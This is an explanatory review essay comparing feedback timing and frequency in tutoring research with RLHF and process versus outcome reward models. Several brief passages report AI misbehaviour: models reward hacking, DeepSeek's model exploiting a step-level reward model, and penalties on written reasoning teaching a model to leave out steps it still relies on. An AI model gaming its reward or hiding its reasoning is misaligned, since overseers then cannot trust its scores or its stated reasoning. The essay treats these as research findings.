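# How often and when learning agents need human feedback: evidence from tutoring research and from training AI

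## What a feedback schedule is, for students and for trained models

A feedback schedule is the rule that sets when and how often a learner gets feedback, on what unit of work, and when the feedback stops. Designers of tutoring software have had to choose such schedules since the late 1960s. AI developers now make similar choices when they train a model on human judgments of its outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), an opinion piece that applies ideas from education research to language models, defines feedback broadly enough to cover both settings, as any task-relevant information that any source gives to a learner.

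A student solving 2 + 3x = 20 in an algebra program types 5x = 20, having added the 2 and the 3 before dealing with the multiplication. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) uses this error to illustrate the program's possible responses. The program can simply mark the line wrong. If the student stays stuck, it can ask whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate, then explain that multiplication takes precedence, and finally supply the line to enter, 3x = 20 − 2. A program that checked only final answers would give no feedback until the student submitted x = 4 instead of x = 6.

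*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two possible replies to a person who tells a language model that they are panicking about a presentation they must give tomorrow. One bluntly advises practice, sleep and less overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single quick run-through before resting. If a paid labeller reads both and picks the warmer one, that choice is a preference label, meaning one recorded human choice between two outputs. The label does not include the labeller's reason, and the model does not go back and improve the losing reply, unlike the algebra student, who goes back and fixes the line.

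### Four choices inside one schedule

Delay is the time between a piece of work and the feedback on it. Andes, a physics tutor, gives immediate feedback by colouring each step green or red as soon as the student enters it. Sherlock, which trains people to find faults in aircraft electronics, holds its comments until the end of the problem, unless a step would badly damage the equipment or hurt the student. VanLehn distinguishes both policies from demand feedback, which SQL-Tutor, a tutor for database queries, gives when the student presses a Submit button. The student can then carry on with the same solution.

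Frequency is the share of the work that gets any feedback. The unit of work is what the evaluator judges, either each step or only the outcome. The unit and the delay can vary separately, though people easily confuse them because a program that judges every step usually does so at once. Sherlock, for example, can replay a finished solution and comment on each step afterward, while a simple homework program that marks a final answer on submission gives outcome feedback with no delay. An experiment that compares instant comments on steps with a mark at the end changes both the unit and the delay, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

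Model training has the same split in its reward models, which are trained to predict judgments and score outputs in people's place. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which learn from whether the final answer was right, from process reward models, which learn from a label of correct, neutral or incorrect on every reasoning step. A step can be labeled correct even if it doesn't lead to the answer.

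The remaining choice is how long feedback continues during training. A tutoring program may stop assigning problems on a topic once the student seems to know it. It may also give immediate feedback to a beginner and delayed feedback to a student close to mastery. VanLehn counts feedback as a kind of scaffold, which is temporary help with a task the learner cannot yet do alone. Gradually withdrawing that help is called fading. For RLHF, the matching decision is when to stop asking people for labels.

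### How a tutoring program works

In VanLehn's account, an intelligent tutoring system runs two nested loops. The outer loop selects a task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes within the task and can check the step, offer a hint and update a record of what the student knows. Programs without the inner loop only collect an answer and mark it.

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes how the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University, give feedback. About 150 American schools were using the tutors' mathematics courses at the time. Each tutor contains an expert system that can solve the assigned problems in the ways students solve them. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to find X and the equation has the form aX = b, divide both sides by a." When the student acts, the program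 compares the action with the results of the rules that apply at that point. It accepts a match and flags anything else, generally without trying to diagnose the misconception. On request, it gives advice at three levels: a reminder of the current goal, a general description of how to reach it, and the exact action to take.

The program also keeps, for each rule, an estimate of the probability that the student has learned it. This student model uses four numbers per rule: the chance that the student knew the rule at the start, the chance of learning it at each opportunity, the chance of guessing right without knowing it, and the chance of slipping despite knowing it. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented values). After one correct step, Bayes' theorem gives 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82, and allowing for the chance that the student learned the rule on that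 step raises the estimate to 0.84. A second correct step raises it to 0.96, whereas an error on the second step would lower it to 0.45.

The student keeps getting problems until every rule in the section reaches 0.95. The program judges this from the practice problems themselves, with no separate test. The threshold is still in use, though it may be somewhat low. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, studied 543 students who used Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp in several African countries. Students who ended a lesson at 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, against 69% for those who ended between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrank to about four percentage points once the statistical model allowed for differences between students and between problems, so much of it presumably arose because some students were stronger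 throughout. Rori also did not enforce mastery, so the study shows a correlation and doesn't measure the effect of holding students back until 0.98.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that its developers have already trained to answer questions, using examples of good answers. This model is the first version of the policy, the learned rule for choosing what to write. Lambert traces the standard RLHF recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022.

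The developers give the policy a prompt and sample two outputs, and a person picks the better one. Once they have enough of these preference labels, they fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the same language model, altered so that it produces a single number r for a whole response. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

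P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 2 and output B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. Developers train the model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the scores.

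The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a simple version of this update. The signal for an output is its predicted probability of beating its rival, minus one half. Output A above would get +0.23 and become more likely, while output B would get −0.23 and become less likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a running average of its own earlier versions. Developers can then collect fresh labels on the changed policy's outputs and repeat the process.

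RLHF is now only part of this later stage of training. Developers also use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so no person judges the output.

### Two schedules in one run

How often a model gets feedback depends on the source. The policy gets scores from a reward model constantly but feedback from people only rarely. In the online method that Asghari and colleagues tested, each round begins with 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and an evaluator chooses between two of them, for a total of 64 choices. The reward model ranks all 16 responses to each prompt and does the same for another 64 prompts that the evaluator doesn't judge, so it scores 2,048 responses in a round with only 64 choices. The evaluator in this test was a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, that stood in for a person.

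Price explains much of the imbalance. Lambert puts a human preference label at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a judgment from an AI model at less than a cent. Human labels also take days to arrive, because outside vendors deliver them in weekly batches, typically under six-week contracts, whereas the reward model can respond within a training step.

Asghari and colleagues compared several schedules for collecting human feedback. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the choices on responses from the starting model, then fit the reward model, then train the policy. In periodic RLHF, they collect more choices at intervals, here every 25,600 choices, each time on responses from the newest policy. In online RLHF, they update both models after every batch of 64. A variant of online RLHF also selects, from the 16 responses, the pair whose outcome the reward model is least certain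 about. All four schedules can use the same number of labels on the same unit of work, a whole response. The first three differ mainly in how far the policy that produced the responses lags behind the current one.

### Performance in practice and unaided performance

Unaided performance is how well a learner does once feedback and scaffolds are gone. A feedback schedule can raise performance during practice without raising unaided performance, and vice versa. Suppose two students each solve ten equations correctly, one working alone and the other pressing the hint button until the program displays each line. Their finished work looks identical, but it is a poor guide to how each would do in an exam.

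VanLehn suggests why they might diverge. When a program points out every error immediately, students don't need to check their own work, and when hints are always available, they don't need to work out how to recover after getting lost. Delayed feedback requires them to do both. VanLehn's article presents this as a design argument and doesn't support it with experimental results. Help also complicates the student model, because a correct step after three hints is ambiguous evidence. VanLehn lists as an open issue whether a program should count help as a sign of learning or of missing knowledge.

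A deployed language model normally has no reward model beside it, so it writes for users unaided. Its counterpart to a student's practice score is the reward-model score during training, and its counterpart to the examination is a judgment of its responses to prompts that training never used. Asghari and colleagues held back 1,000 prompts for this and measured how strongly an evaluator preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's. But the evaluator was the same simulated human that had supplied the training choices, so the test could not reveal whether the policy had merely learned that evaluator's quirks.

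A hint helps a student correct the current answer, whether or not the student learns from it. An RLHF label is used to update the model after it has responded, so it can affect only later responses. A model therefore cannot depend on ordinary RLHF feedback the way a student can depend on a hint button. If training does create dependence, it must come from another kind of help, such as hints placed in the prompt.

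This limits how far classroom results apply to trained models. *What Do Human Tutors Do?* (VanLehn) suggests that people teaching an agent or a robot might use the methods they use with human students. That hypothesis is about the teachers and leaves open whether the learners respond alike. The feedback also differs in kind, since a choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, while a hint can identify the error and explain how to fix it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers, sorted human feedback along nine dimensions, and concluded that pairwise comparison covers very little of the range of possible feedback.

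### Four positions

More feedback is not always better, even for students. Borges and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi in which feedback lowered performance in 38% of the cases analysed. They also find the education literature divided on timing, with four recurring positions.

- Feedback should be immediate and frequent, so that a learner corrects an error before building on it.
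- Feedback should come later and less often, so that learners practise finding their own errors.
- Support should be heavy at the start and fade as skill grows.
- Feedback should come only when the learner needs it, which requires some way of telling when that is.

Researchers disagree on how many human labels a learner needs to reach a given level, and on whether frequent updates or better-chosen questions reduce that number more. They also disagree on whether help during training leaves the learner weaker without it. Students can game the system by extracting answers from hints and feedback without learning the material, and models can reward hack by raising their score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers dispute how much the timing of feedback affects either behavior. The people who give feedback may also tire and judge less carefully, which would limit how often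 they can give useful feedback, even if the learner could use more. If an automated evaluator does most of the judging, someone still has to decide how often people must check it.

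## The case for immediate and frequent feedback

Supporters of immediate and frequent feedback argue that an error is easiest to correct right after the learner makes it, and that late feedback leaves the learner guessing which step went wrong. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, describes a basket in which 40% of the apples have worms and 25% are rotten inside. A student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, and writes P(worm & rot). The tutor says to check the "rot", and the student adds the missing "not". Without that comment, the student might well have multiplied 0.4 by 0.25 and answered 0.10 instead of 0.30. A tutor who said only "wrong" at that point could have meant the set-up, the choice of rule or the arithmetic.

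VanLehn counts the inferences a student makes between chances for feedback. When there are many, a student who is told they are wrong has to search through more reasoning to find the mistake, and a hint may not be enough to get them to the next point where the program can respond. Both problems are smaller when there are fewer inferences.

The designers of the Cognitive Tutors once had another reason for giving immediate feedback, which they later gave up. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) explains that under ACT*, their earlier theory of skill learning, a student forms a new rule from the memory of working through a problem, so a late correction would force the student to connect events far apart in time. Under their later theory, ACT-R, the student learns from the finished solution, so the time between steps doesn't matter as long as the solution contains them.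 Anderson and colleagues still argued on practical grounds that immediate feedback cuts the time students spend on wrong paths and makes their work easier for the program to interpret.

### The LISP tutor experiments

The LISP tutor was an early Cognitive Tutor that taught programming in LISP. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) divided 55 students among four versions of it for the first two lessons of a course. Anderson and colleagues also report a five-lesson experiment from 1991, which used four similar versions and continued up to the difficult topic of recursion.

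| Version | Feedback on errors | 1990 test score | 1991 test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Program interrupts, explains and requires a correction | 55% | 55% |
| Error flagging | Program marks the error and lets the student carry on | 75% | 55% |
| On demand | Program comments only when the student asks | 75% | 58% |
| No tutor | Program makes no comments on steps | 70% | 43% |

The 1990 scores were lower with immediate feedback, but not significantly so. Absences and dropouts had also left the groups unequal in ability, and adjusting for the students' later test results still showed no effect. The time per exercise did not differ significantly either. During practice, the first time an exercise required a given rule, students with immediate feedback applied it correctly 83% of the time, against about 60% in the other groups. They were also slower, and Corbett and Anderson suggest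 that the tutor's strong reaction to each mistake made them cautious. Their extra accuracy did not carry over to unaided performance.

In the 1991 study, all three tutored groups scored higher than the group without a tutor, both on paper and at the computer. The group without a tutor still got some feedback, because students could ask at any time whether their solution was correct. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of help with steps and outcome feedback than of feedback and no feedback. Students without the tutor took about three times as long as those with immediate feedback and still failed to solve 25% of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think these unsolved exercises explain the whole gap in scores, and that students might have closed the gap with enough extra time. This would also explain the 1990 result, because most students could solve the exercises in the first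 two lessons without help.

Neither experiment shows that students learn more from immediate feedback than from the same feedback on request. In the 1991 experiment, students in the on-demand group completed a draft before asking for any feedback in 90% of the exercises, so in practice their feedback was delayed, yet their scores were no worse. Immediate feedback did save time. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) reports the same pattern with a later programming tutor. Students with immediate feedback finished the problems fastest, and the three tutored groups did equally well on tests. Anderson and colleagues regard the time students take to reach a fixed level as a better measure of a teaching method than gains in test scores, because the size of a gain depends on how the test was built.

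Weaker students may gain more from immediate feedback. In the 1990 experiment, each additional point on later tests went with 0.68 points on the first test among students with immediate feedback, and with 1.27 points among those without a tutor. Scores therefore depended more on ability when students had less help, but groups of about a dozen students are too small to establish this firmly. Students who got immediate feedback also judged more accurately how well they had learned the material.

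### Feedback on homework

Results outside programming depend on the setting. Kulik and Kulik (1988), in *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and found that immediate feedback usually worked better in classrooms, with real quizzes and course material. Delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments where people learned the content of a test. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, note that delayed feedback worked better in seven of the eight multiple-choice studies in that review.

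In *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning*, Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021) suspect a flaw in some results that favour delayed feedback. If everyone takes the final test on Friday, students who got feedback on Thursday have seen the right answers more recently than those who got it on Monday. The delayed group may then do better only because it has had less time to forget.

*Does Immediate Feedback While Doing Homework Improve Learning?* (Kehrer, Kelly and Heffernan, 2013) varied only the timing of feedback. Sixty-one seventh-grade mathematics students learned whether their answers were right either while doing their homework or the next day in class, and every student tried both. *Technology-Enhanced Formative Assessment Increases Efficacy of the Homework Review Process* (Kelly and Heffernan) gives the average scores as 67% after immediate feedback and 55% after delayed feedback.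 The effect size was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.77. This is decent evidence of a benefit but very weak evidence of its size.

A related trial with 63 seventh-graders compared feedback during homework with no feedback until the class review. Kelly and Heffernan report that students with feedback scored 69% on a test the next day, and students without it scored 58%. After the review, the scores were 81% and 68%. The homework contained sets of three similar questions, and students without feedback often made the same mistake three times in a row, while students with feedback rarely did. But the feedback group could also retry questions without limit and ask for the answers, so the trial measured the combined effect of feedback, retries and access to answers.

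Both trials used ASSISTments, a web-based homework program. In *Online Mathematics Homework*, Roschelle and colleagues (2016) tested it on a larger scale and found that it raised scores on a standardised end-of-year test, most of all for students who had been weak in mathematics. ASSISTments also gives teachers reports on their students' errors, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to immediate feedback here either.

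More recent work suggests that the benefit depends on what the program tells or asks of the student. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* (2025) analyzed 1,169 feedback messages to 61 chemistry students. Telling students whether a step was correct was associated with faster learning, while explaining the next step before they had made any mistake was associated with slower learning. *When the Finish Line Moves* (2026) examined a feature that assigned extra practice right after an error. Students who got the extra practice did better on the next problem but were less likely to finish the assignment, possibly because it seemed to keep getting longer. Both studies are observational, and students who need more help may differ from the rest in other ways.

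### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

VanLehn's 2011 comparison bears more on how often feedback is given than on how soon. It pools studies of tutoring programs that respond only to answers, those that respond to each step, and those that discuss the reasoning behind a step. Compared with no tutoring, answer-based programs had a mean effect size of 0.31 across 165 comparisons, and step-based programs had a mean of 0.76 across 28. These effects would move an average student to about the 62nd and 78th percentiles of the untutored group, respectively.

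The 0.45 gap between step-based and answer-based tutoring comes from different studies, with different students and tests. Only two comparisons tested them directly against each other. The mean effect was 0.40 in favour of step-based tutoring, and only one of the two results was statistically reliable. Other results in the same table are a reason to distrust indirect comparisons. In 11 direct comparisons, programs that discuss the reasoning within a step did slightly better than step-based programs, by 0.16, though none of the differences was statistically reliable. Compared with no tutoring, however, the same kind of program had an effect of only 0.40, which would make it much worse than step-based programs.

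Giving feedback more often than once per step therefore seems to add little, a pattern VanLehn calls the interaction plateau. In one series of seven experiments, students learned about as much physics from a written explanation of each faulty step as from a computer dialogue or a human tutor covering the same content. However, beginners learned more from a human tutor when the material was written for students who had already taken physics.

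### Credit assignment

AI researchers call the difficulty of finding the faulty step "credit assignment", the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result.

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps, each step is right with probability 0.9, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The probability of a right answer is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Marking an answer wrong raises the probability that any given step is wrong only from 10% to about 15% (0.10 divided by 0.65). On average, about 8.5 of the ten steps in a failed solution are correct, but a simple reinforcement learning algorithm makes all ten less likely.

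These mistaken penalties average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, but the averaging is slow. Suppose the model has two methods for the fourth step, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Complete solutions succeed 35% of the time with the better method and 31% with the worse one. To tell the methods apart by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), an evaluator needs about 200 attempts with each method when checking the fourth step, but about 2,300 when seeing only final answers.

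A short delay in feedback harms a language model less than a student, because the model's text is stored and the label applies to exactly that text whenever it arrives. But delay adds to the policy lag that online RLHF reduces. For language models, the argument for immediate feedback therefore mostly supports giving feedback on each step.

Delay matters when a person watches an agent act and reacts in real time. Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict these reactions and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. In a fast task, the agent may have taken several actions before the trainer responds, so TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it.

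Suppose trainers react between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after an event, with every delay in that range equally likely, and each action lasts 0.25 seconds. If a trainer presses the approval button just as an action ends, the agent divides the credit among the actions that took place in the window from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press. The action that just ended overlaps this 0.6-second window by only 0.05 seconds, so it gets 8% of the credit. The two actions before it fall entirely inside the window and get 42% each, and the one before those gets the remaining 8%. The agent adjusts its prediction for each action in proportion to its share.

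Knox and Stone slowed Tetris down enough that each human feedback signal clearly belonged to one move. With this prompt feedback, their agents cleared about 65 lines a game by the third game. Programs that learned from the game's own score needed far more games before they played well, but the best of them eventually cleared many thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained agents did.

### Step and outcome supervision of language models

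Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful comparison of step feedback and outcome feedback for language models in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). On school-level word problems, outcome feedback produced about as many right answers as step feedback and needed fewer labels. But to get sound reasoning as well as right answers, they needed either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from an earlier best of 14.0%. A reward model trained only on outcomes could partly replace step labels, presumably because it had learned which steps tend to precede right answers.

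*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first error in each, so the labels showed the reward model where a wrong solution first went wrong. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the one trained on outcomes. The two had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that removed this difference. Neither comparison used the reward models to train the model that writes the solutions, so the results apply only to choosing among finished solutions.

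Since then, outcome feedback has done better than these results would suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models but abandoned them because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model.

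A theoretical result supports this. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that learning from feedback on outcomes need not be fundamentally harder than learning from feedback on each step. If the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the additional data needed grows only as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. That can still be a lot of data, as the 2,300 attempts in the example above suggest.

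Other researchers give models detailed feedback without having people label each step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), trained a reward model on outcomes alone and used it to score each small piece of text. Training with these scores was about 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes only. Hübotter and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), used information that a pass-or-fail score leaves out, such as the error message from a failed program. The model processes its attempt again with the message included, and learns from the places where its predictions change. This method also outperformed outcome rewards in programming, tool use and scientific reasoning. The argument that detailed feedback helps locate errors therefore holds up fairly well for models, but there is now much less reason to pay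 people to label every step.

### The cost of step feedback and the risk to unexpected solutions

Step feedback reduces the number of attempts needed but requires more labels for each attempt. In the ten-step example, evaluators who don't know in advance which step matters must label all ten, so 200 attempts require 2,000 labels, close to the 2,300 that outcome feedback requires. In mathematics and programming, step labels also cost more, because a computer can check a final answer for almost nothing, while judging a step takes a skilled person or another model.

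Developers can label the steps of a solution automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. These labels can be wrong because a model sometimes recovers from a wrong step or makes a mistake after a right one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team found that reward models trained on such labels did worse than those trained on judgments by people or by another language model.

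In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) says a step-based tutor costs much more upfront to write than ordinary graded exercises, but adds no grading cost for each further student.

The more serious objection is that step feedback can penalise a good but unexpected solution. The standard LISP tutor accepted only the steps its rules could produce, in a fixed order. The other versions tested unfamiliar code by running it, and Anderson and colleagues report that, of the solutions the tutor did not recognise, only about 5% worked. So when the tutor rejected a beginner's code, it was seldom wrong. The percentage of working solutions would probably be higher for experts, or for problems with many good solutions.

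VanLehn uses two essay questions to show which steps a program can check. It can check an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can list the points the essay should contain. Nobody can list in advance the steps of a good argument about why the blues are popular, so the program can help only with the mechanics of writing. Human labellers are more flexible because they can accept a step they would not have taken themselves, but they still have to understand it. A labeller who doesn't understand an unusual step may mark it wrong, and a policy trained on that label will avoid the step even where it leads to the right answer. Penalties on written reasoning can also teach a model to leave a step out of the text while still relying on it.

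## The case for later and less frequent feedback

People give two reasons for delaying feedback. First, learners who are told about every error immediately get little practice at noticing errors themselves. Second, evaluators can judge advice better after seeing its results. These reasons are independent, so better evaluation is a reason to wait even if the delay doesn't help the learner.

### The guidance hypothesis

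In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on motor skills (learned movements such as aiming a rifle) and proposed what researchers now call the guidance hypothesis. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite explain in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce their errors and harms when they come to rely on it. The hypothesis predicts that learners who get feedback after every attempt will do better during practice than those who get it less often, but worse when they perform without feedback.

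Most of the older experiments could not have found a reversal, because they measured learners only while the feedback continued. Schmidt and Shapiro's 1988 report for the US Army, *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, recommends testing everyone again after a break, with no feedback. A soldier on a firing range can learn the result of every shot, but on a battlefield smoke and dust may hide where the shots land.

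The 1984 review did find a few experiments with such tests. In two of them, learners who heard their result on one attempt in ten were less accurate during practice than learners who heard it every time, but more accurate on a later day. However, every learner heard ten results in total, so the one-in-ten group made 100 attempts and the other group made ten. The extra practice might explain why the one-in-ten group was more accurate later.

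Schmidt and Shapiro therefore kept the amount of practice equal. Their students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Everyone made 102 attempts. One group of 16 heard their time after every attempt, and another group heard it after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the second group's errors were slightly smaller, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

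A second experiment changed the delay and left the amount of information alone. Seventy-two students practised a 1,000-millisecond version of the movement 140 times. They saw their times on a graph after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average bias (how far a student's typical time was from the target) was 22 milliseconds for those who saw each result at once and 52 for those who waited for 15. Ten minutes after practice, the groups did not differ reliably. After two days the order had reversed, with a bias of about 51 milliseconds for the students who had seen each result at once and 26 for those who had waited longest. (One sentence of the report attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but its discussion makes the order clear.)

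The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal, but it appeared only in the bias. Students who had waited were no more consistent from one attempt to the next. Schmidt and Shapiro regard consistency as the more basic measure of skill, because a learner can often correct a bias after a trial or two with new feedback.

The researchers suspected that waiting made students judge their own movements by feel and sound. They compared 78 students in three groups. One group saw their time instantly, another saw it after eight seconds, and the third also waited eight seconds but had to guess their error first. Two days later, the variability of their unaided attempts was 167, 142 and 103 milliseconds respectively. This fits well with the argument about noticing errors. However, two related experiments that varied only whether students guessed gave weaker results. In one, guessing helped only men. In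 the other, which used a faster movement, it had no reliable overall benefit.

Later reviews have not confirmed the reversal. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) concluded that it was not a general effect, though they thought feedback after every attempt was unnecessary. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of less frequent feedback during practice or afterwards. They also estimated that the typical study was far too small to detect a plausible effect. A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, could calculate effects for 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Scores with less frequent feedback were 0.06 standard deviations higher on immediate tests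 and 0.21 higher on delayed ones. The difference between the two is in the predicted direction, but chance could easily produce it (p = 0.47).

So it remains uncertain whether frequent feedback harms motor learning. The same reviews also contain little evidence that reducing feedback does harm, which matters to anyone who pays for each judgment. In the 550-millisecond experiment, students who heard 34 results did at least as well after two days as students who heard 102.

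This does not directly mean that RLHF can use less human feedback. A person who isn't told the result can still learn from an attempt by feeling and hearing the movement. In the standard recipe, a policy learns nothing from an unscored output, so people can score fewer outputs only if a reward model is accurate enough to score the rest. A robot that a person corrects in mid-movement is more like the guided student.

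### Letting students find their own errors

If delayed feedback helps because students practice finding errors, a tutor could teach that skill directly. Mathan and Koedinger tested this idea with a tutor that expects students to perform like an "intelligent novice", who makes reasonable mistakes but notices and fixes them.

Suppose a student wants to convert a column of prices into euros, with the exchange rate in cell B1 of a spreadsheet. The student types =A2*B1 in the first row, which gives the right answer there. When the student copies the formula down, the spreadsheet changes B1 to B2, then B3, and the remaining prices come out wrong. A tutor that demands an expert's formula would flag the student's formula as soon as it was typed. An intelligent-novice tutor would let the student copy the formula and see the wrong results, then guide the student in finding and fixing the error.

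Students who received this kind of feedback understood the principles better, kept their skills longer and did better on new kinds of problem. Yet Mathan and Koedinger think the usual argument for delayed feedback is flawed, and that designers should stop arguing about timing and change what the tutor counts as correct. Their tutor treats a reasonable slip as acceptable and steps in to help the student detect and correct it.

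The result therefore supports giving students practice at detecting errors, which a designer can do without delaying feedback for long. The method depends on errors that students can notice. A column of absurd prices is hard to miss, but a student who misremembers a historical date may see nothing wrong, however long the tutor waits.

### A week's delay in an engineering course

The best-known classroom evidence for delayed feedback comes from Mullet, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences to receive feedback*. They ran two experiments in a signals and systems engineering course at the University of Texas at El Paso. Students did weekly online homework and received worked solutions either just after the deadline or a week later. The exams contained new problems on the same concepts.

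To prevent cheating, the program released solutions only after the deadline. In the first experiment, even the "immediate" group read them an average of 4.1 days after submitting their work, compared with 11.6 days for the delayed group. The experiment therefore did not test feedback given right after an answer.

In the first experiment, one section of the class got the homework solutions earlier and the other got them later. Among the 24 students analysed, those who waited longer scored 92% on the exams and the others 84%, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The two sections had done about equally well on the homework.

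In the second experiment, each of the 36 students analysed switched between the two schedules from week to week. One class section had to open the solutions to get credit, while for the other this was optional. The longer delay raised exam scores by 0.57 standard deviations when viewing was required and by 0.23 when it was optional, although the difference between these effects was not significant. Students opened 94% of the solutions when required to and 47% when they could choose. Mullet and colleagues suggest that some earlier classroom studies favoured immediate feedback because students never read the late feedback properly.

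Of the 29 students who answered a survey at the end of the second experiment, 90% strongly preferred the earlier solutions and nobody preferred the later ones. Most also believed the earlier solutions had helped them more, even though they had tried both.

The benefit of the delay does not seem to come from the delayed group having less time to forget, the flaw that Lu and colleagues suspect in other studies. If it did, the benefit should have been smaller for homework due longer before the exam. But in the section that had to read the solutions, the longer delay raised scores from 67% to 81% for homework due one or two weeks before the exam, and from 63% to 81% for homework due three or four weeks before. These scores come from only about half of the 36 students.

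Mullet and colleagues favour an explanation based on the spacing effect, the well-supported finding that people remember material better when they spread their study over time. Reading a worked solution is a second study session, and the delay moves it further from the first. The students had answered 70% to 83% of the homework problems correctly, so much of what they read was review. Another explanation, that learners forget their wrong answers during the wait and so confuse them less with the right ones, seems unlikely here because the exam problems were new.

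Laboratory results also fit the spacing account. In *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning From Multiple-Choice Tests* (Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2007), people read short passages and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A week later, they remembered more of the answers they had received after a day's delay than of those they had received immediately.

If spacing explains the benefit, teachers don't need to delay feedback. They could give the solutions at once, schedule a review a week later, and probably get much of the same benefit without annoying the students. The engineering course didn't require students to look for their own mistakes during the extra week, so its results offer little support for the guidance hypothesis. They also give no reason to delay preference labels, because a model's parameters don't change between updates, so a pause alone can't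 produce the forgetting and review that make spaced study work.

### Two large trials

Both camps had relied on small experiments. An experiment with two groups of 12 students has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations. When a study of that size reports a significant effect, it is likely to overestimate the effect.

*ManyClasses 1* tested the timing of feedback in ordinary college classes. According to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021), the psychologists Motz and Fyfe recruited teachers from 17 disciplines at five American universities, and the trial covered 2,081 students in 38 courses. The researchers randomly assigned students within each class to get feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later, then compared their scores on later class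 assessments.

The estimated effect of timing was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The interval excludes an average benefit as large as the one Mullet and colleagues found when students had to read the solutions. It counts equally against the claim that immediate feedback generally works better. None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the researchers had listed in advance clearly changed the effect, as some would be expected to if delay helped some groups and hurt others. The researchers saw hints of a modest advantage for delay in some kinds of class, but they had too few of those classes to be sure.

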